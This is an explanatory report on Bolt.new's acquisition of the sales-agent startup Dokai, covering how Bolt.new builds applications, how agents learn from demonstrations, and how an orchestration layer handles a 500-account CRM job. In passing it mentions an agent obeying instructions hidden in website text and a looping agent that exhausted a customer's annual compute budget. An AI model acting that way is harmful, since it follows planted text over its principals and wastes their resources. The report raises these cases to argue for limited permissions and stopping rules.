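# Bolt.new's purchase of Dokai

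## What did Bolt.new buy?

Bolt.new is an online service that builds websites and applications from descriptions in ordinary language. In October 2026 it bought Dokai, a San Francisco startup whose software did research and record-keeping for corporate sales teams. The purchase, Bolt.new's first, included Dokai's technology and brought over its entire team, including its founders, Gerry Fernando Patia and Rio Atmadja. The companies did not disclose the price or any other terms.

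The only public sources on the deal that have surfaced are one trade report and Bolt.new's own statements. Lagonsin (2026) reported the purchase on 12 October 2026 in *Bolt.new buys Dokai to bolster enterprise AI agents*, published by ChannelLife, a news site for technology resellers. Bolt.new summarised the deal in two sentences on its blog, adding that the Dokai team is joining its AI and machine learning organisation. No separate statement from Dokai's founders has surfaced. Lagonsin's article attributes most of its details to Bolt.new and quotes only Bolt.new's chief executive and a Dokai founder. No customer, investor or outside analyst appears in it.

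### The two companies

StackBlitz is the company behind Bolt.new. According to AI Engineer's *Bolt.new* (2025), a conference profile, Eric Simons and Albert Pai founded it in 2017, and its original product was a development environment (the tools programmers use to write and run code) that worked inside a web browser. According to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, the core technology took more than four years to build. By 2022 StackBlitz had 2 million monthly users, most of whom paid nothing, and in late 2023 it still had no clear way of making money from them. Simons and Pai then tried adding a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to write code for users. They built a prototype of Bolt in February 2024, shelved it because the models were too weak, and launched the service that October.

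The company now does business as Bolt.new. Lagonsin calls Simons the chief executive and co-founder of Bolt.new, and both accounts of the deal name Bolt.new as the buyer, though the legal purchaser was presumably StackBlitz. The company now seeks large organisations as customers. In an announcement about its work with Microsoft, Bolt.new claimed that 75% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, use the service. It did not say whether "use" means a company contract or a few employees with accounts.

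Much less is public about Dokai. Patia and Atmadja founded it in San Francisco, but neither account of the deal gives the date. Lagonsin reports that they first worked on AI that learns office workflows from a person's demonstration of each task. They later turned to a product for the sales teams of large companies, which they described as an AI go-to-market engineering platform. The date of that change is also unknown, so it is unclear how long anyone had been using the sales agents.

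### Agents, orchestration and sales work

"Go-to-market work" means finding, ranking, contacting and selling to customers. A firm that sells payroll software might start with a list of 2,000 employers, work out which have been hiring, and choose fifty to call this month. Dokai's agents did the preparatory part of this work. Lagonsin lists researching prospects, sorting potential customers into priority groups (account tiering), filling gaps in customer records with facts from other sources (data enrichment), and tasks in customer relationship management systems.

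A customer relationship management system, or CRM, is a database where a company keeps records of its customers, prospects and sales activity. The payroll firm's entry for a hotel chain would include the name of the person who signs contracts, notes from the last call and the stage of negotiations. Salesforce and HubSpot both sell CRMs, and Bolt.new's home page, *Bolt AI builder*, lists both companies as users.

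An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal. A chatbot asked about the hotel chain would reply with a paragraph, whereas an agent could search the news for hotel openings, look up the chain in the CRM, find that the listed contact left in the spring, search for the successor and correct the record. Salesforce has also applied agents to sales. *Scaling Sales Agents*, by Nagaraju, Joshi and colleagues, describes one that automates follow-ups and other messages to potential customers, on a system that supports more than a million such actions a month.

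In an agent, the language model makes the choices, and other software, called the orchestration layer, splits the job into steps, runs them in order, tracks progress and handles failures. If an agent is checking 300 customer records and the connection to the CRM drops at number 180, a good orchestration layer resumes the job at 180. Without one, the agent may start again from the beginning or make some of its changes twice. *Orkes Shift '26* (Ko, 2026), a blogger's account of a San Francisco event about reliable agents, describes orchestration as preserving progress, recovering from failures and waiting for human decisions.

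Companies with many agents need such a layer most. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Powering agentic AI sales strategy with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) reports that sales representatives at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had more than 20 specialised agents, each for a task such as scheduling meetings, recommending products or checking compliance. The representatives had to know which agent to use for each task, carry the context from one conversation to the next, and combine the results by hand. This orchestration took up time that they could have spent with customers.

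The last item in Ko's description, waiting for human decisions, is known as having a human in the loop, where a person reviews or approves an agent's steps before they take effect. In the hotel example, the agent would propose the new contact and a sales manager would approve the change before it reached the CRM. Lagonsin reports that Dokai's orchestration layer was designed to let agents plan and complete multi-step work inside a company's systems with no person in the loop. The report gives no error rate or customer test to show whether it achieved this.

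### Bolt.new's reasons

Bolt.new expects Dokai's technology to help its own agents with more complex, longer-running software builds. It also expects closer links between the applications its customers make and the business systems those customers already run.

The hope for longer builds seems reasonable. Someone who asks Bolt.new for a hotel booking system needs a database, a sign-in page, a calendar and a payment form, and several of these depend on the others. If the agent loses track of its progress halfway through, the user is left with something that does not work. Recording finished steps and retrying failed ones is much the same problem whether the steps are code edits or CRM entries, so an orchestration layer built for one could be useful for the other. How useful depends on how much of Dokai's software is general-purpose. Rules for ranking sales prospects will not help an agent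 write a payment form, and Bolt.new has not explained which parts it plans to keep.

Links to business systems are closer to what Dokai was already doing. A sales manager can ask Bolt.new for a dashboard of open deals, but the dashboard is of little use until it reads the company's CRM and shows employees only the records they are allowed to see. Large companies tend to add many of their own fields and access rules to these databases, so each connection can take substantial work. Bolt.new can already connect applications to some outside services. Its Microsoft announcement describes a video streaming application, built mainly with Bolt.new, that has Apple and Google sign-in, push notifications and an external database service. Lagonsin therefore writes of strengthening the links to business systems, naming CRM platforms and internal data sources as targets.

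Bolt.new's earlier moves towards large companies had more to do with purchasing and hosting. In December 2025 StackBlitz (2025) announced that customers could get the service through AWS Marketplace, Amazon's catalogue of business software. The Microsoft arrangement covers a similar listing, hosting on Microsoft's cloud, and access to Bolt.new from conversations in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program. These arrangements make the service easier for a large company to buy and run. They do much less to help it get an application working with its customer records, which Dokai's staff had experience doing.

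Simons explained the purchase in terms of Dokai's team. "Enterprise buyers don't care whether an agent demos well," he said in Lagonsin's report. He said they want an agent that does its work every day inside their existing systems, and that Dokai's people had been building one. Patia described a belief that "natural language could run production workflows inside enterprise systems", meaning workflows in live use rather than in a trial. He said Bolt.new would let the team apply the same belief to software in general. Both men had an interest in presenting the deal well, and neither gave a figure or named a customer.

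Simons's emphasis suggests that the deal may have been largely an acqui-hire, the purchase of a company mainly to employ its staff. Bolt.new cited the team's experience as a key reason for the purchase, and the Dokai staff are joining its AI organisation, with no mention of a separate Dokai unit. But Bolt.new has also committed to integrating Dokai's technology and promised features based on it, which it would have had little need to do if it wanted only the engineers. Bolt.new probably wanted both, with the people mattering at least as much as the code, but the price, the size of the team and the state of the product, which would settle the question, are not public.

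The promised features are agents that work through multi-step jobs autonomously and connect directly to CRM tools and internal databases. Lagonsin reports that they were due later in autumn 2026, and Bolt.new wrote in its own summary that the first capabilities would arrive "this fall". Neither gives an exact date or a feature name. The deal was reported in mid-October, so the schedule was short, which suggests either that much of Dokai's software was ready to use or that the first features would be modest.

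### What the companies have not disclosed

The gaps in the record cover most of what an outsider would need in order to value the purchase:

- The price, and whether Bolt.new paid in cash, in shares or in both. A high price would suggest that Dokai had a valuable product, and a low one that Bolt.new was mostly hiring.
- Dokai's revenue and customers. Simons's praise rests on the agents' work in live business systems, but no customer has come forward to describe that work, and the number of companies that paid for it is unknown.
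- Dokai's funding. Without it one cannot tell whether the founders sold from a position of strength or because money was running out.
- The number of staff who moved. Lagonsin writes that the deal brings in Dokai's co-founders, but when the article turns to who is joining, it names only Patia and "the wider Dokai team". Atmadja's move is a fair inference from this, though no statement confirms it by name.
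- The future of Dokai's existing product and of anyone who relies on it.

The last of these matters most to people outside the two companies. Sales teams that use Dokai's agents to research prospects need to know whether the agents will still be running next quarter, and a buyer can tell them without revealing what it paid. Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, also kept the terms private when it bought the startup Blaxel in September 2026. But Dina (2026) reported in *Baseten acquires AI agent sandbox startup Blaxel* that Blaxel, which makes isolated environments for agents to work in, would keep running while Baseten built on its technology. Bolt.new has said where Dokai's technology and staff are going, but has not assured Dokai's customers that the agents will keep running.

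## How does Bolt.new turn a request into a working application?

What Dokai's software can add depends on what Bolt.new's agents could already do. For example, a manager at the payroll firm might want an internal page listing the customer contracts due for renewal in the next ninety days. The manager opens Bolt.new, which its documentation shortens to Bolt, in a web browser and describes the page in a chat box.

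### From prompt to published page

The manager can begin in Plan Mode, where the agent discusses the project without changing code. According to Bolt's guide, the agent can search the web for current technical information in this mode, and the "Implement this plan" button then starts the build. Bolt recommends building in layers, starting with pages and navigation, then adding data, logins, the main feature and any extras, and finishing with the design and publication. The user should test each layer before starting the next.

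Bolt.new passes the request to a language model, which writes the code for the page. According to Contrary Research's early 2025 description of the service, another layer of software tracks changes to files, installs packages (ready-made code published by other programmers) and manages connections to outside services. For the renewals page, the agent might write one file for the table and another for the ninety-day filter, and install a package for date arithmetic.

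The agent can also run the code it writes. According to Bolt's description of its open-source code, the model controls the project's files, server, package manager, terminal (where programmers type commands) and browser console (where a web page's errors appear). If the filter crashes because three old contracts have no end date, the agent can read the error, change the code to skip blank dates and run the page again.

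Bolt.new's figures for this repair work are hard to interpret. In *The vibe coding revolution enters its next phase*, its autumn 2025 announcement of the service's second version, the company claimed "98% fewer error loops", presumably cases where the agent repeatedly tries and fails to fix a fault. On its home page, it now makes the much broader claim of 98% fewer errors. It does not explain in either place how it counted. In its help pages, Bolt warns users not to keep clicking "Attempt fix", because each try uses tokens, the units of text by which the company measures and charges for use. The warning also refers to a chat mode that Bolt.new retired in August 2026, so it may describe older agents better than the current ones.

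The page also needs to store the contracts, and Bolt automatically creates a database when a project needs one. The manager can ask for a login screen in the same chat. The Publish button then puts the page on the web, where Bolt hosts it free at an address ending in bolt.host. On a paid plan, the manager can restrict the page to people whose email addresses end in the firm's domain. Bolt.new saves a version of the project after every prompt, so the manager can restore a working version if a later change breaks the table.

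The company offers this hosting, along with databases and web addresses, under the name Bolt Cloud. Bolt.new may pause a database after six days of low use, which matters for an internal tool that people seldom open. Restoring the database can take a few minutes. The company exempts projects that customers publish on its own hosting.

### What runs in the browser

While the agent is building, the renewals page runs on Node.js. JavaScript is the main programming language of the web, and Node.js is a program that runs it outside a web page. Programmers normally install Node.js on their own computers. An online service can save them from installing it by giving each user a machine in a data centre, but then the service has to pay for the machines.

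StackBlitz developed a third way, called WebContainers, which reproduces a Node.js environment inside a browser tab. It uses WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers can run at close to the speed of ordinary software. The packages install, the project's server starts and the preview appears in the tab, all on the manager's laptop.

The main benefit to the company is a smaller hosting bill. Sacra's *Bolt's browser-native cost advantage* compares this arrangement with that of Lovable, a competitor that rents cloud containers (isolated portions of a server) from the hosting company Fly.io. If 10,000 people have projects open, a service like Lovable pays for up to 10,000 environments, including idle ones. Bolt.new uses its customers' own processors and memory instead. Users also don't have to wait for a remote machine to start, or for each click in the preview to travel to a data centre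 and back.

WebContainers do not reduce the cost of the language model, which Sacra identifies as Bolt.new's main variable expense. In spring 2025 the service ran on a model from the AI developer Anthropic, and its basic paid plan cost $20 a month for 10 million tokens. Contrary Research estimated that those tokens would cost between $22.50 and $45 at Anthropic's published prices for batch processing. It inferred that StackBlitz either had a discount or relied on customers not using their full allowance.

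Several other parts still need servers. The contracts database and the published page have to be reachable when the manager's laptop is off. Some of the application's code also has to run on a server because it handles passwords or payments. Bolt.new puts this code in server functions, which are small programs that run in the cloud when called. The browser does the work of a programmer's computer during the build, and Bolt Cloud handles most of the rest.

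The browser environment also restricts what Bolt.new can build. According to Bolt's list of supported technologies, the server side of a project must use JavaScript, which rules out Python and PHP. StackBlitz introduced experimental support for Python in *Announcing Native Language Support in WebContainers*, but the restriction on Bolt.new projects remains. If the payroll firm has a Python program that calculates renewal prices, the page can call it as an outside service, but the manager cannot bring the program into the project.

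For a long time Bolt.new worked properly only in Chrome and browsers built on the same foundation, such as Edge and Brave. By August 2026 it had added support for Safari. According to Bolt's release notes, previews in Safari run on a server, and users can read their project's files but have to ask the agent to change them. For these users the company presumably bears some of the cost that WebContainers were meant to avoid. How much that matters depends on how many people use Bolt.new in Safari, which the company has not disclosed.

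### How it did in a test

For TechRadar's *Bolt no-code review*, published in July 2026, a reviewer asked Bolt.new for a calculator that shows how much of a cryptocurrency a given budget in dollars, euros or pounds would buy at live prices. Bolt.new took a little over five minutes, while other tools had produced an application from the same prompt in under 90 seconds. The reviewer liked the result, although Bolt.new had added currencies that weren't in the request. Publishing was quick, and the reviewer praised the documentation and the plans for large teams.

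The slow result is a little surprising, because Bolt.new's technology is supposed to cut delay. The tools the reviewer called faster and better included Lovable, which uses rented containers. Most of the five minutes probably went on the model writing and checking code rather than on starting a machine. But this was one prompt, and any such service can get faster or slower when the company switches models.

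The extra currencies were harmless in a calculator, but an unrequested button on the renewals page that emails every customer on the list could do a lot of harm, and the manager would have to notice it before publishing. TechRadar's prompt didn't require a login, a company database or work lasting hours, so a large company can learn little from the test about the jobs for which Bolt.new bought Dokai.

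Reviews of these services also go out of date quickly. All About Cookies' *Bolt.new Review 2026* lists the lack of a visual editor as a weakness, but Bolt.new added one in August or September. The same review calls the free plan weak compared with competitors' plans. TechRadar's reviewer also found the free plan's daily allowance of 300,000 tokens too small to leave enough room for revisions.

### The agents and their settings

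In spring 2026, customers could choose between several of Anthropic's models by name. Bolt.new has since replaced that menu with two agents, Standard and Max. It recommends Standard for small and medium-sized applications and well-defined tasks, and Max for large projects, connected features and problems without an obvious solution. Max does more reasoning at each step and requires a paid plan. Standard should be enough for the renewals page.

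Bolt.new no longer shows customers which model is writing their code. According to its home page, the choice is automatic, "balancing quality and cost". Customers don't have to compare models, and the company can switch to a better or cheaper one without asking them to change a setting. A firm that tested Bolt.new carefully in June could be using a different model in November and be able to notice the change only from the results.

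The exception was a third agent, Bolt Forge, which ran on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users could choose a specific model from GLM 5.3, GLM 5.3 Flash, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek v4 Pro. Bolt.new offered Forge as a research preview from 14 September to 14 October 2026. Because these models cost less to run, Forge had a larger monthly allowance than the other agents. Individual Pro customers got it free, and the company opened a waiting list for a $9 monthly plan that included only Forge.

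In return, Forge users agreed to let Bolt.new share their prompts and code, stripped of identifying details, with partners who train open-source models. Few large companies would accept that for internal software, and Bolt.new did not offer Forge on its Teams or Enterprise plans. It is unclear what happened to Forge after the preview. In November, Bolt's guide to choosing an agent still included Forge for users with access, while the home page showed only Standard and Max.

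Two other features let a company set rules for the agents. Skills are reusable instructions that Bolt.new applies whenever a prompt matches their description. The payroll firm could write one stating that a contract counts as "due" ninety days before its end date, or sixty for customers on monthly terms, so nobody would have to explain this again for the next page. A design system is a company's approved set of buttons, colours, forms and other visual components. Customers on a paid Teams plan can upload theirs, and the agent refers to it when it builds a page. Both features make the results more consistent, but they do not help an agent work longer without a person.

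### Reading company data during the build

Before it bought Dokai, Bolt.new could already reach outside systems through connectors, which use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. Bolt's *Introducing Connectors* lists eight ready-to-use connectors: Notion, Linear, GitHub, Miro, Sentry, Context7, Granola and Jira. Most of these are tools for writing documents, planning work and developing software, and none is a CRM.

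The manager can add other tools by entering the web address of an MCP server, a program that makes a tool's data and actions available to an AI system. Bolt.new could probably connect to the payroll firm's CRM if the CRM's maker offers such a server. The manager would sign in or paste a key, then see a list of the actions the server allows, such as reading, creating or deleting records. According to Bolt's instructions, all of these actions are on by default, and turning one off disables it in all of the manager's projects. The company advises users to turn off any they do not need.

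That advice is partly about performance. A connector adds material to the model's context, the text the model processes. When several connectors are on, each with many actions, Bolt.new can run slower, produce worse results, and use more tokens. Finding the few records an agent needs is therefore better than connecting it to every system in a company.

Connectors give the agent access to a company's data during the build, but they don't give the finished application a live connection to that data. Suppose that on Tuesday the agent reads a Notion page where the sales team has defined its contract types, and uses the definitions to design the table. If a salesperson extends the hotel chain's contract by a year in the CRM on Wednesday, the connector will not update the renewals page. The connector belongs to the manager's personal settings in Bolt.new, and the manager may not even have the project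 open by then.

For the page to show the new date, the application needs its own connection to the CRM. Bolt.new can build one with server functions. Bolt's documentation describes two methods that should suit a CRM:

- The function sends a request to the other system and receives the data in reply. Bolt.new keeps the key for that system in a separate store for secrets, out of the page's visible code.
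- The other system sends a message, known as a webhook, whenever something changes. The function receives it and updates the application's database.

With the first method, the renewals page could request fresh data each time someone opens it. Emailing account managers at eight every morning is harder, because something has to start the function when nobody has the page open. Bolt's guide to server functions does not describe a scheduler. Pro and Teams customers can replace Bolt's own database with one from Supabase, a database company whose service includes a scheduler that can run jobs at set times.

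Before the Dokai deal, a company could already connect a Bolt.new application to its CRM, but someone had to know the connection was necessary, get the right key, describe the work to the agent and check the result. Someone also had to notice when the connection stopped working, which Bolt.new did not make easy. Its server function page shows only the past hour of activity, so if the morning email fails at eight and the manager checks at ten, the page no longer shows the failure.

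### Leaving the agent to work alone

Bolt.new had fewer tools for long unattended jobs. The closest it had was prompt queueing, introduced in August or September 2026, which lets a user add requests while the agent is busy. Bolt.new then works through them in order. The release notes give a limit of 20 prompts, but the FAQ in Bolt's *Prompt queueing is live* says users can queue "as many as you want". The manager could queue the table, the filter, the login screen and the morning email, then review each as it appears.

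If a user closes the browser tab, their remaining queued prompts wait until they return, while prompts from colleagues in the same project continue to run. The queue therefore suits people building together during the day, but a user cannot close the tab in the evening and find the whole queue finished in the morning.

Bolt states in its FAQ that it has no public API, command-line tool or developer kit through which other software could control the service. A CRM could send data to an application built with Bolt.new, but it had no supported way to make the agent start building or repairing one. In October 2026, Bolt's help index listed nothing on scheduled or background agents. Replit, a competitor, documents background tasks for its agent. By default, the user must review and apply the changes from those tasks.

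The user also had to do much of the planning and checking. Bolt says the most common reason Bolt.new builds only part of a request or loses track halfway is a single large prompt with many parts. It advises users to make one change, check that it works and then go on to the next. An orchestration layer is supposed to take over that routine. Bolt.new's saved versions help only partly, because they record the project after each prompt, and the documentation does not describe how to resume a prompt that failed in the middle.

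Bolt.new's help pages do not fully describe how the service works internally. It may already save progress and retry failed steps within a single prompt without documenting it, since customers would not need to read about either.

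## What did Dokai's agents do, and how does such a system work?

Dokai's first product was meant to learn office tasks by watching a person do them. Its second was a set of agents for sales teams. Dokai has not published the architecture of either, but research papers and similar products from 2026 show how such systems usually work.

### From demonstrations to sales agents

Much office work follows rules that nobody has written down. At the payroll firm, a sales assistant who adds a prospect to the CRM might assign it to a colleague by region, except for hospitals, which always go to Maria. A new employee would learn this by sitting next to the assistant for a morning, and Dokai first tried to let AI learn the same way. The alternative is to write instructions, but *UI-Mate* (Tencent Hy Frontier Team, 2026) points out that spelling out every such choice can take as much effort as doing the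 task, so people write short instructions and leave out the details.

Lagonsin gives no reason for Dokai's move into sales. One plausible reason is that sales teams at different companies do similar tasks in the same few CRMs, so Dokai could build an agent once and sell it many times. The main CRMs also have APIs, which let other programs read and change records directly, so an agent doesn't have to find the right button on a screen. It is unknown whether the sales agents still learned anything from demonstrations.

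The tasks in Lagonsin's report fit together as one job. Suppose a chain of bakeries is on the payroll firm's list. An agent could read recent news about the chain (prospect research), add the missing employee count to its record (enrichment) and put it in the top group (tiering). The agent could then move the chain up within that group because the chain is hiring now (prioritisation), and save the result in the CRM with a reminder to call. Enrichment alone can involve many data suppliers. Clay, another go-to-market platform, drew on more than 130 sources in July 2025, according to Contrary Research's *Clay*.

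### How software learns from a demonstration

An agent that learns from a demonstration records what a person does, works out the goal and the rules behind it, and repeats the task on new cases. *AppAgent-Claw* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how one such system handles the recording and replay. The system runs on OpenClaw, open-source software that turns language models into agents.

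The user performs the task once while the system records mouse and keyboard input and groups it into steps. For example, two clicks within 0.35 seconds and four pixels of each other count as a double click, and a pause of more than 0.8 seconds becomes an instruction to wait. For each click, the system also saves a 96-by-96-pixel picture of the target, a larger picture of its surroundings, and the position and size of the window.

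The software then drafts a description of each step and flags typed text that might change next time. A reviewer, either a person or another agent, checks the draft against the screenshots and corrects it. The reviewer may not change the recorded actions. If one is wrong, Song and colleagues recommend recording the task again.

Working out the rules is the hardest part. Suppose the assistant demonstrates the task with a hospital in Ohio and clicks on Maria's name. The recording shows the click but not the reason for it. Maria might handle hospitals, or Ohio, or whatever comes in while a colleague is on holiday. A second demonstration with an Ohio restaurant that goes to someone else would rule out Ohio as the reason, but Maria might still be covering for a colleague. *ShowUI-Aloha* (2026), a paper on another agent taught by human demonstrations, also says that a model has to understand the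 user's intention as well as the actions.

Even with the right rule, a plain recording can fail when the screen changes. If the CRM's maker moves the "Save" button, a program that clicks the old spot will miss it. Companies have had this problem for years with robotic process automation (RPA), where developers write scripts that imitate a person's clicks and typing. *AutoRPA* (2026) reports that such scripts need frequent manual updates when layouts or tasks change.

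Song and colleagues deal with small changes by searching for the target in stages. The system first looks for the small picture near its original position, then for the larger picture across the whole monitor. If both searches fail, it falls back on the position of the click as a fraction of the screen:

relative position = (click position − left edge of monitor) ÷ width of monitor

A click 960 pixels across a 1,920-pixel-wide screen has a relative position of 0.5, which corresponds to pixel 1,280 on a screen 2,560 pixels wide. This calculation helps only if the layout stretches in proportion, which is why it comes last. Song and colleagues designed the system for the same machine and a similar layout, so it would not work after a complete redesign of the CRM.

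A change in the task's inputs is harder to handle than a change in the screen. Song and colleagues advise users to vary only the text of a final message and keep search terms fixed, because a different search brings up different results and later clicks may miss their targets. That restriction is sensible for posting a weekly notice, but it would make the system a poor choice for going through a long list of prospects, where the search term changes every time.

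UI-Mate, the Tencent agent, uses the demonstration as a guide. Its software divides the recording into subtasks, each with a goal, a test for completion and a description of the actions that omits screen coordinates. At every step the agent receives a new screenshot, the list of goals and the detailed actions for the current subtask only. When the screenshot differs from the recording, the agent follows the screenshot, so it can add a missing click or skip one it doesn't need. It starts the next subtask when the screen meets the completion test.

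*UI-Mate* reports that one demonstration raised the share of 33 office tasks an agent completed in full from 17.2% to 35.4%. But each demonstration was a strong agent's successful run of the same task, so the gain is weak evidence that demonstrations help with new cases. The team built a separate set of 45 tasks, with human demonstrations of related jobs, to measure that, but the paper's reported gains come from the same-task demonstrations.

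This method does not solve the Maria problem either. If the completion test for "assign an owner" only checks that the owner field shows a name, the wrong colleague's name will pass.

### Companies with related ideas

Dokai left this field, but investors were still funding it in August 2026, when Skan AI raised $63 million. Skan AI's software takes screenshots on employees' computers and processes them there. According to SiliconANGLE's *Skan AI raises $63M to give AI agents a map* (2026), the images stay on the machine, and Skan AI receives anonymised data about which applications people used, in what order and where they made decisions. The company then builds agents modelled on a customer's best performers.

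Leaving the images behind helps with privacy, but it probably also limits what an agent can learn. Data of this kind could show that the assistant went from a spreadsheet to the CRM and made a choice there, but not that the choice depended on the prospect being a hospital. Skan AI claims that its agents cut the cost per transaction at a large American bank by 32%. Dina (2026) notes in *Skan AI raises $63m to watch staff so agents can copy them* that the figures all come from the company itself.

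Marble Cognition, a Munich startup that launched in November with $3.75 million, records more. *Marble Cognition raises $3.75M for its AI agent workers* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company's desktop program captures screenshots, clicks and keystrokes and turns them into a process map that agents can carry out. Customers can review the data before any AI model receives it, and people stay involved in important decisions. Of the companies here, Marble seems closest to Dokai's original idea, though this comparison relies on a one-line description of Dokai's first product.

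A customer's employees show Kanu AI how they do a task and connect the systems they use, and Kanu AI builds a program that runs in the customer's own cloud. *Kanu AI exits stealth with $11.7m to turn workflows into software* (Dina, 2026) reports the company's claim that one customer's analysis process, which used PDFs, email, spreadsheets, CRM data and mapping systems, went from up to eight weeks to under ten minutes.

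A company can also learn from records that already exist. Interloom, which Fortune (2026) profiled in March, uses support emails, service tickets, call transcripts and work orders to map how experienced staff solve problems. This avoids watching anyone's screen, but it can only capture work that left a written record.

### An illustration with 500 accounts

Dokai's sales agents had to imitate a person's clicks and also get through long lists without losing their place. The orchestration layer handles the second task. Suppose the payroll firm has 500 potential customers in its CRM and wants an agent to sort them into tiers overnight. The sorting rule and numbers in this example are invented, and Dokai's own may have been quite different.

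The firm gives each company up to 100 points. Large employers bring in more revenue, and a company that is hiring or has hourly staff in several states is more likely to be struggling with its payroll. The bakery chain scores as follows:

| Fact | Rule | Bakery chain | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 50 points for 1,000 or more, 30 for 200 to 999, 10 for fewer | 640 | 30 |
| Job adverts in the past 90 days | 20 points for 20 or more, 10 for 5 to 19, none for fewer | 26 | 20 |
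| Hourly staff in more than one state | 20 points if yes | Yes, three states | 20 |
| Reply from a contact in the past six months | 10 points if yes | No | 0 |
| Total | | | 70 |

Companies with 70 points or more go into tier A, those with 40 to 69 into tier B and the rest into tier C. The bakery chain just makes tier A, and a salesperson will call it this week.

The employee count was missing from the CRM. The agent found "over 600 people" on the chain's website and 640 in a news article from May. Both figures earn 30 points, so the agent didn't have to decide which was right. A language model is useful for reading the website and the article, but a few lines of ordinary code are better for adding up the points because they will do it the same way every time.

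### The parts of an orchestration layer

A planner turns the request into a list of smaller jobs: fetch the 500 records, look for duplicates, fill the gaps, score each company, save the tiers, and check the result. The planner can be a language model, or a person can write the list in advance. UI-Mate gets its list from the demonstration.

The model needs the orchestration layer to open the CRM or a jobs website. It writes a short, structured request, known as a tool call, that names a tool and gives the information the tool needs, for example "job adverts, bakery chain, last 90 days". The orchestration layer checks that the request is valid, runs the tool and returns the answer, 26, to the model. At six calls per company, the whole list takes about 3,000 calls.

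That is too much material for the model to keep track of well. UI-Mate gives its model only a limited window of recent steps, so the input doesn't grow with the length of the task, and uses a separate pointer to mark the current subtask. For the 500 accounts, the stored state could be a table with one row per company and a status such as "researched", "scored", "saved" or "on hold". If the server restarts, the program reads the table and continues from there.

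Permissions limit what the agent can do in each system. This agent needs to read company records, fill in missing facts, save a tier and create a reminder. It doesn't need to delete records or email customers, so the payroll firm should give it an account that can do neither. That also limits the damage if the agent mistakes text on a website for an instruction. Kanu's software works through the customer's existing permissions. Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, reports that OpenClaw added approval controls and permissions based on a person's role to its version for teams.

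Some tool calls will fail. If the jobs website is briefly overloaded, the program should wait a few seconds and try again, waiting longer after each failure. If the CRM refuses access, trying again won't help, so the program should report the problem to a person. AppAgent-Claw limits how many times each click can be attempted.

A call can also appear to succeed without having the intended effect, so the layer needs checks. In the talk *Perception Agents*, Barth (2026), a member of Amazon's AGI Lab, argues that an agent that can click through an application still needs to understand what changed. Song and colleagues count a step as successful only when the expected effect appears on the screen. In the tiering job, the program can read the bakery chain's record after saving it and confirm that the tier field contains an A.

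That check wouldn't catch an agent using a news article about a different bakery chain with a similar name, because the wrong tier would still save successfully. To catch this, the program could compare the company's web address or head office in the article with the one in the CRM, or reject an employee count that is far too high or low for the number of shops.

Stopping rules limit time, money and the number of steps. Fortune (2026) reports that a customer of Runlayer, which sells controls for AI agents, found that a looping agent had used up the customer's entire annual AI computing budget in one weekend. The payroll firm could allow twelve lookups per company and stop the whole job if more than 5% of the saves fail. A per-company limit alone would not be enough, because a fault affecting every company could still use all 6,000 permitted lookups.

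The last part is a log, which lets a person reconstruct what happened. It holds more than the stored state, which may keep only the latest status of each company. For the bakery chain, the log should contain the employee count of 640, the article it came from, the points, the version of the scoring rule and the time of the save. A salesperson who wants to know why the chain is in tier A should be able to find the answer in a minute. Kanu lets users open each result to see what the software read and why it reached its conclusion.

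Because Dokai designed its layer to work without a person's approval, the automatic checks and stopping rules matter more.

### When a source, a record or a save goes wrong

Suppose the jobs website stops responding and the agent cannot count adverts for 40 of the 500 companies, including the bakery chain. The agent could easily treat the missing counts as zero by mistake. The chain would then get 50 points instead of 70 and fall into tier B, so nobody would call it.

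A better program works out the lowest and highest scores the company could have. The bakery chain has 50 points without the adverts and could have up to 70 with them, so its tier is uncertain and the program puts it on hold. A law firm with 60 employees in one state and no recent reply has 10 points and could reach only 30, so it belongs in tier C whatever the jobs website would have shown. If the missing number can't change the tier of 29 of the 40 companies, only 11 have to wait.

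Duplicate records cause a different kind of error. A cleaning company appears in the CRM under its current name, with 1,150 employees, eight job adverts and hourly staff in several states, and scores 80 points, which puts it in tier A. It also appears under its former name, with 180 employees, no adverts, staff in one state and a contact who replied in June, two months before the run. That record scores 20 points and falls in tier C. One salesperson would be told to call the company while another ignored it, and the caller would not know about the June reply.

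The program can look for matching web addresses, phone numbers or tax numbers before it scores anything. The cleaning company scores 90 points when its two records are combined. But merging records is often hard to undo, and two branches of one company may share a web address while buying payroll software separately. Unless the match is very clear, the agent should propose merging the records and leave the decision to a person. If the list contains three such pairs, six more records go on hold.

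This leaves 483 companies whose tiers the agent can save. It saves the first 312, but the connection to the CRM fails during the 313th. The program sent that request but received no reply, so it can't determine whether the CRM saved the tier.

Sending the tier again is safe, because setting a field to A twice still leaves an A. But the agent also creates a reminder for every tier A company, and if it repeats that request, the salesperson may get two. The usual remedy is to give each reminder a unique label, such as the run number followed by the account number, and to check for that label before creating another. The program should also track the tier and the reminder separately, in case the CRM saved one and not the other.

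Meanwhile, a salesperson may have moved company 350 from tier B to tier A after a good phone call. The agent calculated the company's score an hour earlier and would move it back to B. To avoid this, the agent can check when the record was last changed and keep the salesperson's edit if the change came after the agent read the record.

At the end, the program reads the tiers back from the CRM and counts the companies. If it finds 62 in tier A, 171 in B, 250 in C and 17 on hold, the total is 500 and it has lost none of them, though the count cannot show whether the tiers are right.

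### Fixed workflows and plans made by the model

The payroll firm could run this job as a fixed workflow, with the same steps in the same order for every company, or it could give the model the goal and let it choose the steps. Salesforce AI Research, which built a tool that replays a task from a single recording, says developers often have to rebuild traditional scripts when an application's interface changes. It says agents that interpret the screen with a model adapt better but behave less consistently.

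Suppose a supermarket group bought the bakery chain last month. A fixed workflow has no step for checking ownership, so it gives the chain 70 points and puts it in tier A. A model with more freedom might find news of the purchase, establish that the supermarket group runs payroll for all its businesses, and recommend that nobody call the chain.

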